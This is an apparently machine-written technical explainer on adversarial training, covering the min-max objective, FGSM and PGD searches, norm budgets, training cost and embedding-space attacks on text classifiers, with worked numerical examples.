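# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: the method, its effect on decision boundaries and its cost in clean accuracy

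## Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier robust to small input changes designed to cause errors. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the allowed change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then trains on the changed copy with its correct label. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, mostly between 2013 and 2017, and nearly all measurements of it still come from images. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counts it among the few kinds of defence that have withstood strong attacks, but says it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training take much more computation.

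Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought this weakness to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered correctly classified images so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, and the networks then misclassified them. They could make AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classify randomly chosen photographs of quite different things as "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. Here the term means an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

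### The classifier, its boundary and its attacker

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It uses many adjustable numbers, called weights (θ), to compute a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is close to 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, until the average loss is low.

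The same calculation, carried one step further back, yields the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker can use it to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary, and an adversarial example lies just beyond it. Szegedy and colleagues in effect estimated margins when they looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range, a problem they could solve only approximately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang et al., 2023) describes this problem alongside a second one, which is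 to find the highest loss that a change within a fixed size limit can produce. Adversarial training uses the second problem. The two are related through the margin, since an adversary can flip a correct prediction only when the limit reaches the margin.

Three image collections supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each.
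- CIFAR-10 holds small colour images in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers each.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs, which its standard benchmark version sorts into 1,000 classes.

Each trained classifier is scored on such a collection in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's standard leaderboard, points out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for a one-layer network under the usual limits on the changes. People therefore report, as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a named attack of a named size, a figure that a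 better attack could lower but not raise.

The attacker is usually assumed to know everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A network's weights are hard to replace because doing so means training again. Another reason to assume a white-box attacker is that robustness against an attacker who knows the model also covers attackers who don't, while the reverse is not true.

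Carlini and colleagues give a reason to look for adversarial examples even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for the worst case might find a failure.

### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Early explanations had instead attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

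Take a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and an image the size of those in CIFAR-10. The score is w·x + b, the weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values plus a constant, and a positive score means class +1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let an image of class +1 have a score of +0.5. The adversary may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The most harmful choice is to lower every pixel value that has a positive weight and to raise every one that has a negative weight, each by the full amount. One pixel value then contributes a drop of only 0.0003. But all the contributions have the same sign, and together they come to

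$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46 and the prediction flips. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is cross-entropy for two classes, rises from 0.47 to 0.95. (Pixel values already near 0 or 1 have less room to move, so on a real image the drop may be somewhat smaller.)

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the adversary's. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

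In general the shift is ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. For an image, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels even though the limit per pixel is fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the MNIST digits 3 and 7 apart, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25, using the rule above, it misclassified 99%.

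It is less clear whether this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it does, because designers choose network components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. They supported this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that treats the loss as if it were linear in the input. It caused an error rate of 89.4% in a nonlinear MNIST network at the same limit. The linear approximation is therefore good enough to break an ordinarily trained network, but it is incomplete. Later work found successful perturbations that point partly against the input gradient, which would be impossible if the loss were purely linear.

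### The objective and what a low value would mean

The later work in question is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which also gave adversarial training its now standard statement:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

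Here S is the set of perturbations δ that the adversary may make, and D is the distribution that the images and labels come from. With the weights held fixed, the inner maximisation is the problem of attacking the network, which means finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on one example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. The adversary moves second and sees the weights, which is the white-box assumption. In practice, an average over the training examples replaces the expectation. Each example has its own δ, so the inner problem splits into separate searches, one per image.

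Mądry and colleagues valued this form because it defines a goal that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of nearly every input, so no attack within S, known or unknown, can succeed often. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability of one half or less. If ρ(θ) were 0.01, the adversary could therefore fool the classifier on at most 1.4% of inputs.

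The guarantee covers only the changes in S. It also concerns the whole distribution, while training uses a finite sample, so a low value on the training images may not carry over to new ones. Finally, it depends on the true maximum, which is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, groups the available methods by what they compute: a local search along gradients gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, exact combinatorial methods give the maximum itself, and convex relaxations give an upper bound. Training nearly always relies on the gradient search, so a low loss on the perturbed training images may mean that the network is robust, or only that the search was poor. A low value of the objective may also be unattainable. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still misclassified more than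 half of the test images under their hardest attack.

For the two-class linear model the inner problem has an exact solution, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived, and it shows what the objective rewards. The logistic loss falls as y(w·x + b) rises. This quantity is the score counted as positive when it is on the correct side, and many texts call it the margin term, although it is a score and not yet a distance. The adversary wants it as low as possible. Each coordinate of δ can be set on its own, and the best choice is δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which takes ε|wᵢ| off the total. Summing over the coordinates gives

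$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\big[\,y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big]\big)\Big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The formula as printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y as well, which is right only for the class +1.) The maximisation has vanished, and what remains is an ordinary minimisation over w and b, and a convex one.

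In the example above, dividing the score of 0.5 by ‖w‖₁ = 30.72 gives a margin of 0.016, or about 4/255, measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. The adversary was allowed a change twice that size. For a network with many classes, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) computes the corresponding margin by dividing the gap between two class scores by a suitable norm of the difference between their gradients. For a deep network this is an estimate, because it replaces the scores with their linear approximations.

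A second classifier reaches the same score of +0.5 on the same image with only 768 weights of ±0.01, a quarter of the original number, and zeros elsewhere. Its clean loss is also 0.47, so ordinary training on this image does not favour either classifier. The adversary can now lower the score by only 0.24, so it stays positive at +0.26. The worst-case loss is 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the first classifier. The min-max objective thus favours weights that do not rely on small contributions from thousands of pixels.

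This resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the term here is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin. An added penalty keeps shrinking the weights however good the predictions are. With deeper networks on MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, while a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left training stuck with more than 5% error on the training set.

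### Where the formula came from

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 wrote about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. It later became the standard form of robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that seeks solutions that remain good when the data are slightly wrong. The modeller specifies an uncertainty set, a range of values that the true data might take, and minimises the loss under the worst of them. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) note in *Understanding Adversarial Training* that several standard statistical methods are equivalent to robust optimisation. For instance, least-squares regression with an ℓ1 penalty on its coefficients has the same solution as an unpenalised regression in which an adversary may disturb the columns of the data by a bounded amount. The logistic case above is similar, in that a bound on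 the change to the data becomes a penalty on the weights.

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. NIST traces them back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and two 2004 papers that showed how to evade linear spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, independently of Szegedy and colleagues, used gradients to find adversarial examples.

Training on adversarial examples began as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing part of it, and mixed it into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way had an error rate under 1.2% on clean test images, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on the weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers as well as the images. Their search for adversarial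 examples was too slow for wide use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient step, trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss, and remarked that the procedure can be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary.

Two papers from November 2015 built on that remark. Huang and colleagues wrote out the full min-max objective for any loss and any norm, and showed that the logistic case of Goodfellow and colleagues is a special case. Shaham and colleagues arrived at the same objective from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training image. They approximated it by alternating one ascent step on the input with one descent step on the weights.

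The min-max formula was already known in 2017, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They say their work differs in how it handles the inner problem. Earlier papers had regarded this problem as hard and settled for a one-step approximation. Mądry and colleagues presented evidence that repeated gradient steps (projected gradient descent, PGD) solve it well enough in practice, and they trained and tested against this stronger search.

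### Choosing the norm and the budget

Before training, the practitioner must choose the set S of allowed perturbations. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all perturbations whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the adversary change every pixel, but each only slightly. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 ball allows a larger change in one place if the changes elsewhere are smaller. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 ball allows drastic changes to a few pixels.

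Croce and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) add an ℓ1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 and use 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2.0 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1 for MNIST. Older papers often write the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget as 8, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255.

These budgets differ in severity, and which is harshest depends on the classifier. For the first linear classifier above, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and a score of +0.5, the three CIFAR-10 budgets compare as follows.

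| Norm | Budget | Largest drop in the score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.96 | −0.46 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | +0.22 |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 0.12 | +0.38 |

The same classifier, given the same image, fails in the first row but is robust in the other two. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

According to Croce and colleagues, the usual budgets are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere inside the ball. MNIST can have a budget nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because almost all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and the two remain distinguishable after a shift of 0.3. Once the budget exceeds 0.5, the adversary can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this to question Shaham and colleagues' report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The attack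 in that test must have been far weaker than the worst case. Below 0.5, the choice of budget is partly convention, and some perturbed images may no longer fit their label even at accepted budgets.

A norm ball also excludes many changes an attacker could make. Rotating an image slightly or shifting its colours changes nearly every pixel value by a large amount, but a person hardly notices. NIST describes physical attacks too, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. It also reports that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing any gradients. To evade malware detection, an attacker can make large changes to a program as long as it still does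 its harm.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls while accepting that they match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so passing this test is necessary, though far from sufficient. The argument is strong when the realistic attacker can also make the tiny changes, for instance by uploading an image file. It is weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign and so cannot control each pixel. In either case, the norm ball makes a claim precise enough for others to try to refute.

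A model that is robust in one norm may not be robust in another. Maini and colleagues found that training against several norms at once often produced models that were robust in some of them but vulnerable in the rest. Their own method searches all three norm balls together at every step. It reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the worst of the three attacks, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations.

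Liang and colleagues object to using a single preset budget. Robust accuracy at 8/255 depends only on whether each image's margin is above or below that value. Two classifiers could have the same robust accuracy even if one fails at 9/255 on most of the images it classified correctly at 8/255, while the other stays correct on its own up to 16/255. Liang and colleagues recommend instead estimating the margin of every test image, the problem Szegedy and colleagues started from.

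## Finding the worst input by iterated gradient steps

Adversarial training needs an algorithm to search the chosen perturbation set. Training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 100 passes requires five million searches, so the algorithm has to be fast. It also has to be strong, because a weak search misses the perturbations that raise the loss most and leaves the network untrained against them. The two standard methods, FGSM and PGD, follow the input gradient. FGSM takes one large step, while PGD takes several small ones and recomputes the gradient after each.

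### One step: FGSM

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) at the clean image. For a small perturbation δ the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Only the sum depends on δ, so the adversary needs to make the sum as large as possible. As with the linear classifier of the previous section, an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary set each δᵢ on its own, and each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. This is the fast gradient sign method:

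$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in the loss} = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The rule uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly.

The prediction is accurate only to the extent that the gradient stays the same between x and x + δ, and in a deep network it changes. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, to a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. It classified 27.5% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 1.2% under seven steps of PGD, so most of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of FGSM's search. Training on FGSM alone is also risky, because the network can end up with no robustness to multi-step attacks.

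### Many steps: PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the FGSM step repeatedly in 2016. Mądry and colleagues later pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for large optimisation problems with constraints, and they started it from a random point. The method is called "descent" because it lowers the negative of the loss, though many papers call it projected gradient ascent. According to *Evasion Attacks* (2026), researchers who compare the two methods still often treat PGD as the stronger reference attack.

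For one image x with label y, an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, the search runs as follows.

1. Draw each coordinate of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point x + δ, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Replace each coordinate of the gradient by its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Add α times these signs to δ.
5. Project δ back into the norm ball, by resetting any coordinate above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε.
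6. Clip the image to valid pixel values, by resetting any value of x + δ above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0, and adjust δ to match.
7. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then hand x + δ and the correct label y to the outer minimisation.

In one line, with Π standing for the projection and the clipping together,

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y))\big).$$

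For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 5 and 6 confine each pixel value to an interval. For example, a pixel at 250/255 with a budget of 8/255 can move between 242/255 and 255/255.

An ℓ2 budget changes the random start, the step and the projection. The start is now a random point in the ℓ2 ball. For a fixed Euclidean length of δ, the linear gain g·δ is largest when δ points along g, so the step becomes α·g/‖g‖₂. Pixel values with larger gradients now move further. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Liang and colleagues clip to valid pixel values before shrinking the perturbation. The result satisfies both limits because shrinking moves the image towards x, which is itself valid. It may not be the closest such point to the image before clipping.

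The ℓ2 case also shows when one step is enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) assumes that the loss is locally convex, which puts the worst perturbation on the surface of the ball, and derives the condition

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

At the worst point, the gradient is parallel to the perturbation. The one-step attack computes the gradient at δ = 0 and takes a perturbation of size ε in that direction. Repeatedly recomputing the gradient at the perturbed point and resetting the perturbation to match its direction converges to the worst point if 2ε times the curvature of the loss, divided by the size of the gradient at x, is below 1. When this ratio is close to zero, the first perturbation is already close to the worst one. The ratio grows with the budget ε, which is one reason FGSM does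 better at small budgets than at large ones.

### A search worked by hand

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the adversary changes them by d₁ and d₂, counted in brightness levels out of 255. Each change may be at most 8 in either direction, and the loss rises by

$$d_1 - \tfrac{1}{8}d_1^2 + d_2 .$$

The gradient is (1 − d₁/4, 1). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss up to d₁ = 4 and lowers it beyond that, while brightening the second always raises it. The maximum is therefore at (4, 8), where the loss has risen by 4 − 2 + 8 = 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, both searches start at zero and neither pixel is near the end of the valid range.

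FGSM computes the gradient (1, 1) at the start and jumps to (8, 8). The linear approximation predicts a rise of 16, but the true rise is 8 − 8 + 8 = 8. The first pixel contributes nothing because the second half of its move cancels the gain from the first half.

PGD with a step size of 2 proceeds like this:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Signs | Point after the step | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
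| 1 | (1, 1) | (+1, +1) | (2, 2) | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (+1, +1) | (4, 4) | 6 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, +1) | (4, 6) | 8 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, +1) | (4, 8) | 10 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, +1) | (4, 10), projected to (4, 8) | 10 |

From the fifth step on, each gradient step moves the second pixel outside the allowed range and the projection moves it back, so the search stays at the maximum.

Other settings do less well on the same problem. Two steps of size 2 reach only 6, which is worse than FGSM. Seven steps of size 1 stop at (4, 7), with a rise of 9, because the second pixel has not had time to reach its limit. With a step size of 3 the search passes through (3, 3) and (6, 6) and then alternates for ever between (3, 8) and (6, 8), where the rises are 9.875 and 9.5. The sign step doesn't get shorter as the gradient does, so it keeps jumping over the peak. (Landing exactly on d₁ = 4 in the table was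 a matter of luck with the starting point.)

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

The steps together must be long enough to cross the perturbation set. A search that starts at the centre needs ε/α steps to reach the edge, and one that starts near the opposite edge may need almost twice as many. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they used 7 steps of 2/255, a total of 14/255. They used sign steps because α is then the distance that each pixel value moves, which makes the step size easier to choose. Ten steps have since become common practice for CIFAR-10, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). With the paper's step size of 2/255, the total is 20/255, enough to cross the ball from one side to the other.

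More steps find somewhat worse inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD was 50.0% accurate against a seven-step attack and 45.8% accurate against a twenty-step one, and they reported that other settings lowered accuracy only a little further. On MNIST, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%.

The number of steps an image needs is hard to predict. Liang and colleagues ran a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size on 88 CIFAR-10 images, for up to 500 iterations, and on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for up to 1,000. The iteration with the highest loss varied widely between images. For most images, it came after the point where AutoAttack, the standard test that includes this variant, stops by default. Even 500 or 1,000 iterations may have been too few for some images. Plain PGD doesn't measure how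 close the perturbation it returns is to a maximum, so its user can't tell whether the search stopped too early. Liang and colleagues built a solver that reports such a measure.

In training, people stop the search early to save time. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, argue that a network is still learning basic features early in training and does not need accurate adversarial examples. Their method starts with a few large steps, then steadily increases the number of steps during training and shrinks the step size in proportion. It gave similar or slightly better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. Two steps throughout training appear to be too few. In an example they plotted, two-step PGD no longer found a strong adversarial example by the tenth pass through the data.

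The attacker can also strengthen the search with restarts, running PGD from several random starting points and counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Twenty restarts lowered the MNIST accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from restarts within a training step, since each pass through the data already starts the search for each image from a new random point.

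The remaining choice is which loss to maximise. Cross-entropy is the natural choice for training because the outer minimisation lowers the same loss. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can instead use a margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. The margin loss avoids a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network gives the correct class a probability close to one. Taking the sign of that gradient restores the step to full length, unless rounding has already made the gradient zero.

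The choice of loss made little difference in tests by Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8% after 30 PGD steps on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, and 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy. Bartoldson and colleagues check their models with 40 PGD steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss because this takes little compute, and say that it tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

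### The cost of each training step

Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass computes the network's scores for a batch of images. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the signals passed between layers, so the whole step is equivalent to about three forward passes.

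A PGD step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much compute as a forward pass. The whole step is equivalent to about two forward passes, and ten steps to 20. Bartoldson and colleagues train with TRADES, a loss that combines the error on the clean image with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack, so the search needs one extra forward pass on the clean image. Computing the final loss on both versions of the image and updating the weights takes the equivalent of another six. The total is 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of an ordinary training step.

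By the same count, plain adversarial training, which updates the weights on the perturbed image only, takes as much compute as 2K + 3 forward passes with K steps. That is about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training for ten steps, 5.7 times for the seven steps first used on CIFAR-10, and nearly 28 times for the forty used on MNIST. A single step takes only 1.7 times as much, which explains why researchers keep trying to make one-step training work.

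### Why the search succeeds on a problem that looks intractable

Unlike the loss in the two-pixel example, which had only one peak, the loss of a deep network is not concave in its input and may have many peaks. Gradient ascent can climb only the peak it starts on.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's final loss depends on its starting point. For each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around the image and ran it until the loss stopped rising, on both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. On each network, the final losses for any one image were tightly grouped, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained network. In a smaller set of runs, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

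The runs found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance of roughly 1.4, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball around an image thus seems to contain many separate maxima of similar height. If so, one run per image gives the outer minimisation nearly as high a loss as many runs would, whichever maximum it finds.

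Mądry and colleagues drew from this the idea of a first-order adversary, meaning any attacker who uses only the values and gradients of the loss. This class is broad, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods. The researchers conjectured that no such attacker would find much higher maxima than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all of them. They compared this with modern cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. Attackers with less information did worse, as the conjecture suggests. When the seven-step perturbations came from an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, the original kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when the attacker used the original's gradients.

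These results don't prove that no worse input exists, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If ascent from more than about 1 in 30,000 starting points led to a much higher peak, the experiment's 100,000 starts would probably have found it, but they provide little evidence about peaks reached from a smaller share. In high dimensions, a region can be wide and still have a tiny share of the volume. For a CIFAR-10 image, a box half as wide as the ball in each of the 3,072 coordinates fills about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of it. The experiment also covered only ten images. The losses would also be grouped together if the network's gradients were misleading and every run failed in the same way.

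Maxima with similar losses can still give different predictions. On MNIST, twenty restarts lowered accuracy by nearly three points even though the maxima had similar losses. For an image close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can change the prediction.

### What theory says about reaching a maximum

Gradient ascent might not reach even a local maximum, because it could stall at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but some directions still lead upwards. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied a network with a single hidden layer and a squared-error loss, under an ℓ2 budget. They proved that, with high probability, ascent with a small enough step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η². If the step size then shrinks in a suitable way, the search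 converges to the maximum itself.

The proof first shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so every step that ends there raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to η, and the search must soon reach the surface. It then shows that the surface has no saddle points where the search could get stuck. This agrees with the common observation that PGD perturbations usually use the whole budget.

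The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It assumes random weights, as in a network before training, so it describes only the very start of adversarial training. The budget must be small, and the width of the hidden layer must grow as the number of inputs to the power 5/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, that would be around half a billion hidden units, ignoring constants. The steps follow the gradient itself, not its sign. Deng and colleagues use a smooth activation function, softplus, while many image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a surface may contain local maxima, saddle points and local minima.

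Other results avoid the difficulty by assumption. Ye and colleagues prove that their training scheme converges, but only if the loss is strongly concave within each perturbation set. The loss would then have only one maximum in each set, which is hard to reconcile with the many distant maxima in the restart experiment. Without that assumption, even a proof that PGD reaches a local maximum would not show that it finds the worst input. The case for PGD on trained networks therefore rests on experiments.

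### Searching word embeddings

The search cannot take small gradient steps on text, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". It usually perturbs the embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers into which the model first converts each word or word fragment. The search holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, and takes projected steps as it would on pixels, but without clipping to a valid range. FreeLB, a widely used version, takes three steps with normalised gradients and a budget between 0.15 and 0.6, in the settings given in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The perturbed embeddings usually match no actual text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped embeddings perturbed with a budget of 0.1 back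 to the nearest vocabulary entry and recovered the original text every time, on all six tasks. Real attackers have to change words, so robustness to embedding perturbations carries over only in part. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested this on BERT, a standard language model, with an attack called TextFooler that replaces important words with near-synonyms. On film reviews, PGD training raised the accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 12.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.2%. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it raised the accuracy under attack from 25.3% to 46.9%. An attacker can also use the embedding search itself and then replace each perturbed embedding with the nearest real word. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked four toxicity classifiers this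 way and succeeded on between 33% and 69% of the texts.

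## Updating the weights and balancing clean against adversarial loss

Once the search has found a perturbed image, the outer minimisation updates the weights to lower the loss on it. In the standard method, this is an ordinary training step with the perturbed image in place of the clean one. It is not obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Training only on perturbed images tends to lower clean accuracy, so most later methods change the loss to better balance accuracy on clean and perturbed images.

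### The training loop

The practitioner chooses a perturbation set, the PGD settings, a learning rate η and a batch size B. Training then runs as follows.

1. Start from random weights θ.
2. Draw a batch of B training images with their labels. On CIFAR-10, crop and flip the images at random, as in ordinary training.
3. For each image xᵢ, hold the weights fixed and run PGD from a new random point to find a perturbation δᵢ.
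4. Compute the loss on each perturbed image with its correct label, L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).
5. Treating each δᵢ as a constant, compute the gradient of these losses with respect to the weights.
6. Move the weights a small distance against the average gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

7. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of passes through the data is complete, lowering η at set points along the way.

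Many researchers keep the weights from whichever pass had the highest accuracy under attack, because robust accuracy can fall late in training.

Step 5 needs a justification. The perturbation depends on the weights, yet the gradient ignores this. The shortcut is easy to check for the two-class linear model, whose worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ budget is log(1 + e^(−m)) with m = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of this loss with respect to w is

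$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\big(y\,x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big).$$

The loop instead fixes δ = −ε·y·sign(w) and computes the ordinary gradient at x + δ, which is −y(x + δ)/(1 + e^m). Since y² = 1, the two expressions are equal.

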